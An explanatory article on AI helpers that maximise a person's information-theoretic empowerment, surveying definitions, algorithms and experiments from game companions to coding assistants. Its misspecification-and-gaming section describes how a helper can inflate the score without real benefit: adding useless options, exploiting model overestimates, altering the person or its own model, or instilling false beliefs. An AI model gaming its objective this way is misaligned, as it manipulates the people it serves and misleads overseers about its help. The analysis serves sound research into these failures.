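# Estimating another agent's empowerment from a model of that agent: how the estimate goes wrong and how it can be gamed

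## Empowerment, and what a helper must know to compute it for someone else

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can change what that agent later perceives. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in *Empowerment* (2005) as a general-purpose drive for animals and machines. An agent with this drive and no particular task prefers situations that leave more options open. A bacterium surrounded by sugar, a chimpanzee of high rank and a person with money in the bank all have more options, and Klyubin and colleagues wanted one quantity to capture what these cases share.

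In later proposals, a helper, meaning an AI system or robot, acts to raise a person's empowerment rather than its own. This is attractive because the helper doesn't have to find out what the person wants. But it must know what the person can do and perceive, and for that it relies on a model of the person. If the model is wrong, the empowerment estimate is usually wrong too, and even a correct estimate can rise without the person benefiting.

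### From mutual information to empowerment

Information theory began with messages. A sender puts a signal X into a channel and a receiver gets a signal Y out, possibly garbled. The entropy of Y, written H(Y), measures the receiver's uncertainty before anything arrives. It is 1 bit for a fair coin toss, 3 bits for eight equally likely outcomes, and in general −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), where p(y) is the probability of each outcome. Some uncertainty about Y may remain even for someone who knows what went in, and H(Y|X) measures that remainder. Mutual information is the difference between the two, the number of bits that the output carries on average about the input:

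I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Take a box with two buttons and a lamp. The left button turns the lamp red, the right one green. Someone who presses each button half the time sends 1 bit per press. Someone who presses the left button nine times in ten sends only 0.47 bits through the same wiring, because an onlooker could have guessed the colour most of the time. So mutual information depends partly on the wiring and partly on the habits of whoever is pressing. Channel capacity takes the habits out. It is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve:

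C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y)

For this box the capacity is 1 bit, whoever presses. If the lamp changed colour at random, it would be zero.

Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent's body and surroundings as a channel of this kind. The input is a sequence of n actions starting at time t, written Aₜⁿ, and the output is the state of the agent's sensors n steps later, Sₜ₊ₙ. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

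𝔈ₜ = max over p(aₜⁿ) of I(Aₜⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

The number of steps n is the horizon.

Klyubin and colleagues deliberately put the agent's own sensors at the receiving end, so that empowerment counts only differences the agent can perceive. Without such a choice, it would be unclear whether turning a page with the left hand is a different act from turning it with the right. The two are the same if judged by which page ends up open, but different if judged by what the reader feels and sees along the way. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives any effect of this, directly or indirectly, the ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can detect the firing.

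In a deterministic world, each action sequence has exactly one result, so H(S|A) is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of the outcome. That entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely, so empowerment equals log₂ of the number of outcomes the agent can reach and tell apart. Salge, Glackin and Polani show this in an introduction to the field, also titled *Empowerment* (2013).

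Suppose an agent on a grid can move one cell north, south, east or west, or stay put, and senses only its own position. On open floor with a horizon of two steps, it has 5 × 5 = 25 action sequences. These end in 13 different cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 13, about 3.70 bits. In the corner of a walled room, the same 25 sequences end in six cells, so its empowerment is only log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits. If the agent on open floor chose evenly among all 25 sequences, its mutual information would be about 3.54 bits, because it would finish where it started five times in 25 but two cells due north only once. It reaches the maximum of 3.70 bits by picking one sequence for each cell and choosing evenly among those 13. Salge and colleagues reproduce a map of a 10 × 10 maze, computed in the same way for five steps, with values from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which correspond to between 11 and 46 reachable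 cells. With noise, counting cells no longer works, and the capacity must be calculated iteratively.

### What the maximising distribution is for

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes the action probabilities that achieve the maximum as "a device for scoring the state", though they are easy to misread as a plan of behaviour. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) gives the example of a cliff. An agent may prefer to stand where it could jump, because jumping leads to one more distinct outcome, and still never jump, because the fall would break it or leave it with a long climb back. In the simplest scheme, such an agent works out which states each possible next action could lead to, computes the empowerment of those states, and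 takes the action with the highest average score, using the probabilities only to compute the scores.

People who want something choose their actions from a quite different distribution than the maximising one. Somebody who wants a coffee walks to the kitchen, while the maximising distribution gives some probability to walking to every reachable room. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), which proposes a rival measure based on goals, says that the maximising policy "has no real use" and is typically close to random.

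A helper can score a situation by the person's empowerment without the hard task of predicting what the person will choose. But this treats the person as able to use every option perfectly, including options they would never find or would fumble. To compare its own next moves, the helper usually still has to predict the person's actions, because the situation each move leads to depends on what the person does in the meantime.

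### The person's channel, seen from the helper's side

Salge and Polani set out the two-agent case as a formal stand-in for Asimov's Three Laws. A person and a robot share a world, each with their own actuators and sensors. The channel from the robot's actuators to its own sensors gives the robot's empowerment, which Salge and Polani offer as a heuristic for self-preservation. The channel from the person's actuators to the robot's sensors measures how far the person can influence what happens to the robot. To help the person, the robot chooses actions that increase the capacity of the channel from the person's actuators to the person's sensors. The robot is at neither end of this channel, but it affects the channel as part of the person's surroundings, for example by blocking or clearing a doorway.

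In one simulation, a laser bars the person's way, but the robot can safely block the beam with its body. The person's computed empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then move past the barrier. It is low when the robot stands right beside the person and gets in the way. When the robot is far away, its position makes no difference. The incentive to block the beam also disappears when the person is too far from the barrier to cross it. The calculation therefore produces behaviour that looks considerate without any rule about lasers or any guess about where the person wants to go.

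The calculation does need a good deal of information about the person, however. The helper, or whoever builds it, must supply the following.

- Who counts as the person. The helper has to pick the human out of the scene, and in large settings it may have to settle who counts as human at all, a problem that Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, expect to arise much as it does in welfare theory.
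- The person's action repertoire, the set of actions that the helper takes the person to be capable of. In the laser simulation these are movements across the floor.
- A sensor model, which fixes the differences between world states that the person can perceive. Salge and Polani let their simulated person sense only the person's own position, so only mobility counted. They warn that the choice makes "a big difference" to which human capacities the robot ends up protecting.
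- The world's dynamics. The helper can do without a complete theory of the world, but it needs the stretch that leads from the person's actions to the person's later sensor readings, and it needs it in causal form: what would follow if the person did this? A robot can learn about its own arm by moving it. It cannot move the person's arm at will, so mostly it watches actions that the person chose for their own reasons, and those reasons may be connected with the outcome. People carrying umbrellas get rained on more than other people do, and the umbrellas are not the cause.
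- The horizon. With one step, an agent shut in a small room can score the same as an agent in an open field. With 100 steps, every cell of the 10 × 10 maze gets the same score, because every cell is reachable from every other. For people there is a further difficulty. A short horizon may be enough to make a robot stop a bullet, but it leaves out whatever restricts someone now and benefits them later, as many environmental laws do.
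- The helper's own future behaviour. A call button opens a door only if the helper is going to answer the call. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make this explicit by averaging over the helper's policy: the probability that the person's action leads to a given next state is the sum, over everything the helper might do, of the probability that the helper does it times the probability that both actions together produce that state. A change in the helper's plans therefore changes the person's score, even if nothing else in the room has moved.

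Salge and Polani write that identifying the human, their possible actions and their perception "is not a trivial problem". They argue that the approach carries over to many situations once somebody provides a reliable way of detecting humans and plausible, if heavily simplified, models of human perception and action. For the forward model, which predicts what follows from an action, they mostly assume that a sufficiently accurate one already exists and refer to known learning methods, which had worked for machines learning about themselves. In the physical experiment they describe, a robot follows a human around obstacles and learns how the environment responds to the robot's actions. The learned model doesn't include the human's behaviour, and the following is hard-coded. These results are encouraging for robots that compute their own empowerment, but they provide little evidence about learning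 another agent's channel.

Klyubin and colleagues wanted a quantity that an agent could work out from its own sensors and actuators, without a "god's eye view" of the world. A helper has to reconstruct another agent's sensors and actuators from outside, so it needs much of the knowledge of the world that the definition was meant to do without.

### Misspecification and gaming

Even an agent computing its own empowerment gets only an approximation. Salge and colleagues point out that the actual value depends on the agent's real body in the real world, so a poor world model can skew the estimate. A helper has the same problem when it models someone else's body. Misspecification is a mismatch between the model of the person and the actual person. For example, if a helper's model wrongly assumes that a wheelchair user can climb stairs, the helper will credit them with an upper floor they cannot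 reach, and it may estimate no gain from repairing the lift. This error doesn't involve anyone exploiting the model, and a different mistake could just as easily have made the estimate too low.

Gaming is raising the computed score without making the person better able to attain their goals. It requires no intention to deceive, because a procedure that searches for high scores will find ways to do this if they exist and are easier than real help. A misspecified model often makes gaming possible, but gaming can also happen when every detail of the model is right. It can happen in three ways.

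One way to game the estimate is to change the world so that the person's empowerment rises, and is calculated correctly, without any benefit to them. Klyubin and colleagues gave an example, though they did not present it as a defect. An animal living in total darkness gains no empowerment from having eyes. If it can produce a flash that its eyes can see, keeping both the eyes and the flash raises its empowerment, whether or not the flash is useful. A helper could keep giving a person abilities like this indefinitely. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that in some environments the helper policy with the higher empowerment score gives the person a board of switches irrelevant to all the goals under consideration, and blocks every one of those goals. A more accurate model of the person would not help, because the model contains no error.

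Another route is to steer towards states where the model overestimates empowerment. If ten rooms each offer a person exactly 3 bits, and a helper's estimates are off by one bit, up or down with equal chance, the helper will almost certainly score at least one room at 4 bits and take the person there. The errors average out over all the rooms, but the helper picks the room with the highest estimate, so its choice favours overestimates. Heitzig and Potham warn of this danger in their 2026 paper, where they describe actions that "only seem to be empowering" because the model is wrong or the measure leaves out some aspect of power. They have the robot maximise softly, which means it takes high-scoring actions more often than others without always taking the top one. This weakens the pull of any single overestimate but doesn't correct it, and the robot will sometimes pass over an action that really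 was the best.

The remaining route is to change the model or the person. Klyubin and colleagues observed that an agent can raise its own empowerment by moving to a better place or by modifying its sensors and actuators. For a helper, the second option means modifying someone else or its model of them, and changing the model is likely to be easier. In the same 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham imagine that faults in training, in the model's level of detail or in the choice of possible goals could lead to "convenient" but inaccurate world models, and so to "wishful thinking", especially about human behaviour. They report no observed case and want independent testers to probe this scenario.

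In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham let the modelled person's rationality vary between situations, which gives the robot a more specific incentive to seek out situations where that person is more rational. These might be situations where the person has a quiet room and enough time to think, or ones where the model merely rates the person as more rational. They add that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another where accurate beliefs would leave them less able to reach their goals, and they leave open whether this would be undesirable. Both points concern their goal-based measure, but a helper that maximises empowerment has similar opportunities wherever it can influence the person or the model.

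Changing a person counts as gaming only when it raises their estimated empowerment without improving their ability to get what they want. Glasses change someone's sensors and physiotherapy changes their actuators, and both normally help. Comparing the model with the person may not reveal gaming, because the two will match if the helper has altered the person to fit the model.

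## How existing helpers estimate another agent's empowerment

Since 2016, researchers have built a few helpers that act on an estimate of another agent's empowerment. The earliest calculate the channel capacity more or less directly, in worlds small enough to allow it. Later ones replace it with quantities that are easier to compute, some of which measure something rather different. Each helper also needs a model of the person, and these models have changed from a programmer's list of permitted moves to a language model that predicts the next words of a program.

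### Calculating the capacity itself

The standard method for a channel with finitely many inputs and outputs is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. It needs a table that gives, for every action sequence a, the probability p(s|a) of each later sensor reading s. From there it goes round a loop:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability p(a).
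2. Work out how likely each sensor reading is overall: q(s) = Σ p(a) p(s|a), summed over all sequences.
3. For each sequence, compute D(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / q(s)], summed over all readings. This is the number of bits by which the results of that sequence stand out from the average.
4. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power D(a), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Sequences with distinctive results gain weight, and sequences that merely duplicate the results of others lose it.
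5. Go back to step 2. In every round the capacity lies between log₂ Σ p(a) 2^D(a) and the largest D(a), so the loop can stop once these two numbers are close enough.

Suppose the box with two buttons and a lamp develops a fault. The left button still always turns the lamp red, but the right one turns it green only half the time and red otherwise. Someone who presses both equally often now sends 0.311 bits per press. In the first round, D is 0.415 for the left button and 0.208 for the right, which moves the left button's probability from 0.5 to 0.536. Further rounds take it to 0.6, where the mutual information reaches the capacity, 0.322 bits. Fewer rounds are needed without noise. On the open grid where 25 two-step sequences end in 13 cells, a single round spreads the probability evenly over the cells.

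The algorithm uses the table without checking it against the actual person. If the table describes someone with a different body, the algorithm returns the exact capacity of that body's channel instead of the person's.

Salge and Polani's laser scene has continuous positions, so Blahut–Arimoto does not apply to it directly. They mention approximations for such cases, including a fast one that treats the channel as linear with Gaussian noise. Their result for the laser is a greyscale map of the room, without values in bits. The person is fixed at one spot near the barrier, and the shade at each point shows how high the person's empowerment would be if the robot stood there. The map is a proof of principle, showing where the robot would have an incentive to move.

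### A companion in a dungeon game

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, put a similar calculation to work in a small turn-based game. A player, a computer-controlled companion and some enemies share a grid, and each can step in any of four directions, shoot or stay idle. The companion chooses the action that maximises a weighted sum of three expected capacities:

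0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.2 × companion's own empowerment + 0.3 × transfer empowerment

Transfer empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the companion's actions to the player's sensors. It is meant to keep the companion where its actions can affect the player. Guckelsberger and colleagues found the weights by experimenting.

To compute each of the three capacities, the companion looks two actions ahead. For each action open to it, it simulates the enemies' replies and computes the player's empowerment in the resulting situation. It then simulates each action the player might take next and computes the other two terms. The enemies are easy to predict because they always shoot at or chase the nearest opponent. The player is harder to predict, so the companion treats every player action as equally likely, except that a "trust" assumption rules out moves likely to kill the companion.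 The programmers also wrote the player's sensors by hand, and these register the player's position, orientation and health, any characters within two cells, and whether the game is running, lost or won.

When an enemy is about to shoot the player, the companion kills the enemy if the player's empowerment has any positive weight. In another scene, the companion follows the player through a narrow corridor. It would avoid the corridor if it considered only its own empowerment, because there is little room to move. Near the player, it prefers diagonal cells, where it doesn't block the player's moves. If enemies threaten both of them at once, the companion first gets itself out of danger and then deals with the player's attacker. But if the player has only one health point left, the companion sacrifices itself.

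At first, the companion protected the player only when its lookahead exceeded the player's health, because a hit that wouldn't lead to death within that lookahead removed no options. Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this by making a character's actions less reliable as its health falls. At half health, an action has half its usual chance of working and otherwise has no effect. In the many games that don't weaken wounded characters this way, the companion would protect the player better by using a less accurate model of the player's body.

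The evaluation is qualitative. Guckelsberger and colleagues designed the scenes, described and filmed what the companion did, and left the experience of human players to future work. The scenes therefore show that the calculation can produce sensible behavior, at least in the situations the researchers chose.

### Why larger problems need proxies

With six actions to choose from, the companion has to consider 36 two-action sequences. At a horizon of ten actions, it would have to consider about 60 million. The Blahut–Arimoto table needs a row for each sequence and a column for each sensor reading that could follow, and the companion needs a new table for each situation its next move might lead to. Continuous positions make the calculation harder still, because the possible outcomes can no longer be listed one by one.

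Salge and Polani describe several shortcuts. A program can keep only the action sequences with meaningfully different results and build longer ones from those. It can also sample the sequences, which works when states are discrete and the world is deterministic and doesn't branch too widely. Neural networks can approximate the capacity, in one case without an explicit model of the world. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) judged even these methods too slow for a helper that learns while a person is using it. They wanted a score that a computer could produce many times during a game, and would accept less accuracy to get it.

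### Scoring the spread of outcomes

AvE stands for "assistance via empowerment". The helper learns by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a numerical reward, and the reward has two parts:

R = R_original + c × (estimated empowerment of the person)

The first part covers everything the task demands anyway, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets how much the person's empowerment counts beside it.

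Du and colleagues started with a grid where counting outcomes was still feasible. A simulated person walks straight towards a goal unknown to the helper, and blocks that only the helper can move stand in the way. To estimate the person's empowerment, the helper samples 1,000 trajectories and takes the logarithm of the number of distinct final arrangements of person and blocks. It assumes that the person can step into any free neighbouring cell.

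The rival helper inferred the goal from the person's movements. When the person started in the centre with a block on each side, they always reached the goal if the rival had two candidate goals and one of them was right, taking 2.57 steps on average. The success rate fell to 55% when neither candidate was the true goal, and to 50% when every cell was a candidate. In the failures, the rival had typically put a block on top of the goal, and the person then waited beside it, giving the rival no further movements to learn from. With the empowerment helper, the person reached the goal in all 100 trials but took 4.8 steps on average. Inferring the goal is therefore better when a helper has a short and reliable list of what somebody might want, and Du and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

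For continuous worlds, a proxy replaces the count. The computer simulates some random action sequences from the current state and computes the variance of the final states. On the grid, the person took longer with this proxy but still almost always reached the goal. In the central scene the person always arrived, after 6.71 steps on average. In a scene with the person trapped in a corner, the success rate was 99%, because the less accurate score occasionally led the helper to block the goal.

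Variance and capacity can rank situations differently. If a person can reach only two places on a line, ten metres to the left and ten metres to the right, the variance is 100 and the capacity is 1 bit. If another person can reach ten places spaced one metre apart, the variance is only 8.25, but the capacity is 3.32 bits. The variance proxy therefore ranks the first situation much higher, even though its capacity is lower. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy also assumes strong signals and equal noise everywhere.

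They tested the proxy in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot sees the craft's motion and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the flags, and chooses from the same six thruster commands as the player. At each state, the computer runs ten random trajectories and adds 0.001 times the variance of the craft's final positions to the copilot's reward. The rest of the reward depends on landing at the right site, so the experiment measures what the bonus adds to ordinary training.

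This calculation uses almost no information about the person. The player and copilot steer the same craft, and the bonus measures how widely the craft's final positions could vary under random commands. A player with slow reactions gets the same score as an expert in the same state. The copilot has to learn anything specific to the individual player from the rest of its training.

The bonus helped most of the simulated pilots. It raised the share of successful landings from 8.5% to 30.7% for a pilot that gives a wrong command 30% of the time. It made no real difference for a pilot that tends to repeat its previous command (38.4% without the bonus, 37.3% with it).

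Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each of two copilots, in varying order. They landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that had the bonus (p < 0.0001). They also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They rated their control higher with it too, 4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions asked. Participants' comments suggest that the copilot steadied and slowed the craft but somewhat reduced their control of the side thrusters. With too large a weight on the bonus, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

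The helper nearly doubled people's success in a hard game. This is good evidence that the bonus works as a training signal, but much weaker evidence that the variance of random trajectories tracks what a particular person can do.

### Giving another agent more choice

Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, dropped the channel from actions to sensors and scored the other agent's choices instead. They call that agent the leader, and they define choice in three ways:

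- Discrete choice is the number of states that the leader can reach within a given number of steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after that many steps, given how the leader behaves.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's very next action. It is the cheapest of the three, since it requires no lookahead at all.

In a deterministic world, the logarithm of discrete choice equals empowerment, provided the leader can tell the states apart. Entropic choice and immediate choice differ from empowerment because they depend on how the leader tends to act. A leader that is certain to walk north across an open field has an immediate choice of zero, while one whose next action is less predictable scores higher in the same field. Entropic choice also lacks the term that empowerment subtracts for noise, so its value can rise when wind blows the leader about at random.

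The experiments used three simulated settings: a grid world with doors, a foraging game, and a game of tag in which the helper can protect the leader from pursuers. In the grid world, the helper learned how the leader moves by watching it. In the other two, it used the leader's real policy, the rule by which the leader picks its actions. The helpers performed about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better, which supports using choice as an objective. But in foraging and tag, the helper's model of the leader's behaviour was guaranteed to be correct, whereas a helper assisting a person would not have that person's real policy.

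### Learning the person's influence from experience

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues tried to do without any hand-written model of the person. They define effective empowerment as the mutual information between the person's current action and the state at a randomly chosen later moment, with nearer moments more likely to be chosen. The helper tries to maximise the sum of these values over time, giving less weight to later ones.

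This quantity is calculated from the person's actual action probabilities, without searching for the ones that would maximise it, so despite its name it isn't a channel capacity. Someone who favours one button on the undamaged two-button box therefore scores below the capacity. The change is practical, because a helper can only collect data on what the person does, not on what a far more capable user of the same buttons would do. The drawback is that the number now mixes what the world allows with how the person tends to behave.

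To estimate it, Myers and colleagues train neural networks to produce three lists of numbers, or representations. One describes the current state together with both agents' actions, another describes the state and the helper's action only, and the last describes a future state. In training, the networks see a batch of moments along with the futures that followed them, and they learn to match each moment with its own future rather than with the others. This is contrastive learning. Once training has converged, the difference between two matching scores approximates, up to a constant,

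log [ P(future | state, helper's action, person's action) / P(future | state, helper's action) ]

This quantity measures how much better one can predict the future after learning what the person just did. It is 2 bits if the person's action made the observed future four times as likely, and zero if the action made no difference. The helper receives this quantity as its reward and keeps learning by trial and error while the networks continue to update.

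Myers and colleagues also prove that, with a long enough horizon, the square root of effective empowerment is at most a constant times the person's average reward. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a certain average reward, but when effective empowerment is low, the bound allows either high or low average reward. The average is over a uniform distribution of possible reward functions, so for someone with one particular goal, the theorem doesn't show whether the helper's effort goes towards that goal or towards others. The proof also assumes that the person favours better actions according to a specific mathematical rule and that every state stays reachable.

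The first test used a harder version of Du and colleagues' block puzzle. With two blocks, the new method and AvE ended up about equal, though AvE learned faster. With more blocks, up to ten, the new method earned clearly higher rewards, and AvE did worse than a helper that acted at random.

The other test was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The simulated person here was a policy trained to imitate recorded human play. These were the average rewards in the three kitchens:

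| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the person's reward | AvE | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The random helper beat AvE in all three kitchens and beat reward inference in the Cramped Room, so part of the new method's lead over these rivals comes from how badly they did. The new method still beat the random helper by a substantial margin in every kitchen.

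In one episode, the helper waited for the simulated cook to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another onion to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. Filling the second pot might have been more efficient, but following the cook's lead gave the cook's action more effect, which is what the reward measures.

The method doesn't require a theory of what the person wants, but it does require a record of every action the person takes. It also assumes that the person and the helper have the same view of the state, so it treats the person as able to perceive everything in the state. Myers and colleagues did not test it with real people.

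### Language-model assistants

By 2025, researchers had applied the idea to language models. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner measured the AI agents' own influence and found that effective empowerment correlated strongly with performance on web-browsing tasks. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues focused instead on the user's empowerment. They trained assistants that suggest code while the user writes a program. The user can accept or reject each suggestion, then continues typing.

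The Empower method is based on the observation that when a programmer types predictable code, such as boilerplate, the keystrokes carry little information about what the program will become. An assistant that writes the predictable parts and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make will bring the programmer to that decision sooner.

To build the training examples, Ellis and colleagues cut a finished program at a random point and use a language model to estimate how likely the following text is. They keep the longest continuation whose negative log-likelihood is below a threshold η, so its total probability is above 2 to the power −η. Suppose the model gives the next four tokens (words or pieces of words) probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.6. The product is 0.91 after three tokens and 0.55 after four. With η = 0.32, as in the simulated tests, the total probability must stay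 above about 0.80, so the assistant learns to suggest the first three tokens and stop.

The mutual information between the person's next token and the future text can't exceed the entropy of that token, and the negative log-likelihood is a rough, one-sample estimate of that entropy. Predictable text therefore has low effective empowerment, but so can unpredictable text. The name a programmer gives to a variable is hard to guess and usually changes nothing that matters, yet Empower would stop before it just as it stops before the choice of an algorithm. When it runs, the finished assistant imitates continuations that a filter selected in advance, rather than computing anybody's empowerment.

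Language models stand in for the person in three different roles, which are easy to mix up.

- The model that predicts the person is the untrained version of the assistant itself. For an assistant built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before the new training, and likewise for the two other assistants, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. It sees only the code written so far and not the programming problem. A "decision" is therefore any place where a model that doesn't know the task is unsure how the code goes on.
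- The "human" programs in the training data came from Gemma-3-27B-it, a larger model, which wrote one attempted solution for each of 4,138 competition problems. Ellis and colleagues did not remove the attempts that failed.
- The simulated programmer in the main tests was Gemma-3-27B-it again, this time with the problem in front of it. In a second set of tests, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct took over both of Gemma's roles.

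On 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition programming, Gemma solved 17.6% with the help of the Llama assistant trained with Empower. It solved 7.0% with the best alternative built on the same model, which had learned to always suggest the next 20 tokens of the program. Empower also scored higher, 0.150 to 0.057, on a measure that discounts each correct solution for the text the programmer had to read and write. With Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer, Empower's lead depended more on the assistant, ranging from 28.2% against 17.0% for the Llama assistant to 21.8% against 19.8% for Qwen3-8B. The second gap is about the size of the statistical error. The comparisons are all between assistants, with no figure for the simulated programmer working alone.

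Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each worked on one of two short Python problems, first for 25 minutes without help and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One was the Llama assistant trained with Empower, and the other was the Llama model without that training, with its suggestions capped at 20 tokens.

| | Empower | Untrained, capped |
|---|---|---|
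| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletions were statistically significant. Participants also found Empower's suggestions more relevant in 61% of cases, but with so few participants, this result could easily be due to chance.

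People evidently liked an assistant that interrupted less and wrote less at a time. It is harder to say how much of this is due to the stopping rule, because the study did not include an assistant that made fewer and shorter suggestions without using that rule. After a pilot study, Ellis and colleagues also set the threshold η to 4, a different value from the one in the simulations, which allows continuations with a probability as low as one in sixteen. The published measures cover what people preferred, accepted and deleted, but not whether they solved the problem more often.

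These 18 programmers and the 20 Lunar Lander players are the only real people in any of the experiments. The other experiments simulated the person, and in some of them the helper had access to the rule that determined the simulated person's actions.

### What each helper assumes about the person

The table lists the source of each system's model of the person. "Hand-written" includes anything the designers took from the rules of a game.

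| Helper | Person's actions | Person's sensors | Person's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salge and Polani, laser scene | Movement across the floor (hand-written) | Own position only (hand-written) | None needed for the map, which fixes where the person starts |
| Guckelsberger and colleagues, game companion | Step, shoot or stay idle (hand-written) | Own position, orientation and health, nearby characters, state of the game (hand-written) | All actions equally likely, except those that the trust assumption excludes (hand-written) |
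| Du and colleagues, block puzzle | A step into any free neighbouring cell (hand-written) | Positions of person and blocks (hand-written) | Sampled trajectories, with no knowledge of the person's goal or policy (hand-written) |
| Du and colleagues, Lunar Lander | The same six thruster commands as the copilot (hand-written) | Final position of the craft (hand-written) | Random commands in the score (hand-written); the copilot adapts to the player's inputs (learned) |
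| Franzmeyer and colleagues | Observed moves in the grid world (learned); the leader's own actions elsewhere (supplied) | Every difference between states counts (hand-written) | Observed in the grid world (learned); the leader's real policy in foraging and tag (supplied) |
| Myers and colleagues | Recorded at every step of joint play (logged) | The same state that the helper sees (hand-written) | Implicit in the networks' predictions (learned from joint play) |
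| Ellis and colleagues | Writing the next piece of text (hand-written) | The later text of the program (hand-written) | Predictions of the untrained assistant model (learned), applied to programs written by another language model (logged) |

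## Wrong assumptions about the person's actions and body

For most of these helpers, a programmer listed the actions the person can take. This list is easy to get right in a game, where all players have the same controls, but harder for people, whose bodies differ. Including actions the person can't take can raise their computed empowerment but never lower it, while omitting actions they can take can lower it but never raise it.

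### Why an extra action never lowers the score

Empowerment is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing among the actions can achieve. Now add one action to the repertoire and change nothing else: the old actions have the same results as before, and the sensors and the horizon stay the same. Every old way of choosing is still available, because the new action can simply have probability zero. The maximum over the longer list therefore can't be smaller than the maximum over the shorter one. If A is part of a larger repertoire A′, then

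C(A) ≤ C(A′)

Some added actions don't change the capacity. In the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, D(a) measures how much an action's results differ from the average results. A new action raises the capacity only if its D, measured against the average results under the best way of choosing among the old actions, is greater than the old capacity. If the undamaged lamp box gets a third button that turns the lamp red or green at random, that button's D is zero and the capacity remains 1 bit. If the third button turns the lamp blue instead, the capacity rises to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. If the blue button exists only in the helper's model, the helper's estimate is about 0.58 bits too high.

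Over several steps, one wrong entry can add much more than that, because it can make other places reachable. Someone who can climb a single stair can then use all their ordinary movements on the level above.

The rule holds for channel capacity but not for some of the substitutes that are easier to compute. A person who can move one metre left or right has a capacity of 1 bit, and if they choose at random, the variance of their final position is 1. Adding the option of staying put raises the capacity to 1.58 bits but lowers the variance to 0.67. If a helper scores the variance of random trajectories, as Du and colleagues' does, its estimate can therefore be too high or too low when its list of actions is too long.

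### A step the person cannot climb

For example, a helper has time to prepare one of two rooms for a wheelchair user, but its model wrongly assumes that the person can climb a step. Room A has eight places to go, but six are on a raised area behind a step. Room B is level and has four places to go.

| | In the helper's model | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Room A | 8 places, 3 bits | 2 places, 1 bit |
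| Room B | 4 places, 2 bits | 4 places, 2 bits |

The helper prepares room A because it calculates that room A gives the person one bit more than room B, when it actually gives one bit less. The inflated score does harm only because the error affects the two rooms differently. If the error had added two bits to both, the helper would have chosen room B.

Missing actions can be just as harmful. If the person can move from the wheelchair to an armchair by holding on to a rail, but the helper's list of actions doesn't include this, the helper will compute that removing the rail doesn't reduce the person's empowerment.

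A single ability can change whether an agent has more or less empowerment near an object. Klyubin and colleagues mapped an agent's empowerment in a grid with a box in the middle, using a horizon of five steps. An agent that can't push the box has less empowerment near it, because the box is in the way, but an agent that can push the box and perceive where it ends up has more, because different routes leave the box in different places. A helper that was wrong about whether the person could push the box would bring them to it when it should keep them away, or the other way round.

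### Rebuilding a home for the wrong body

A person can leave a room that doesn't suit them, but changes to the room itself are harder to escape. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) studies an agent that rebuilds its surroundings in a simulated world of blocks, similar to Minecraft. The agent starts on top of five layers of earth, in a space three blocks wide, three deep and eight high. It can move, pick up a block, put it down or destroy it. Before each turn, it predicts the result of each possible action and simulates 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions from each result. It then takes the action whose sequences end in the largest number of different places.

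Salge and colleagues gave this controller three different bodies. The climber can step up one block, while the non-climber can't. The flyer can also move straight up and down, and it doesn't fall. After 1,000 turns, the climber had typically dug into the ground and used the earth to build staircases. The flyer had cleared away the blocks in the middle, since blocks only get in a flyer's way. The non-climber had mostly left the ground alone, because it couldn't get out of a hole. An observer who saw only the blocks could have worked out how each builder moved.

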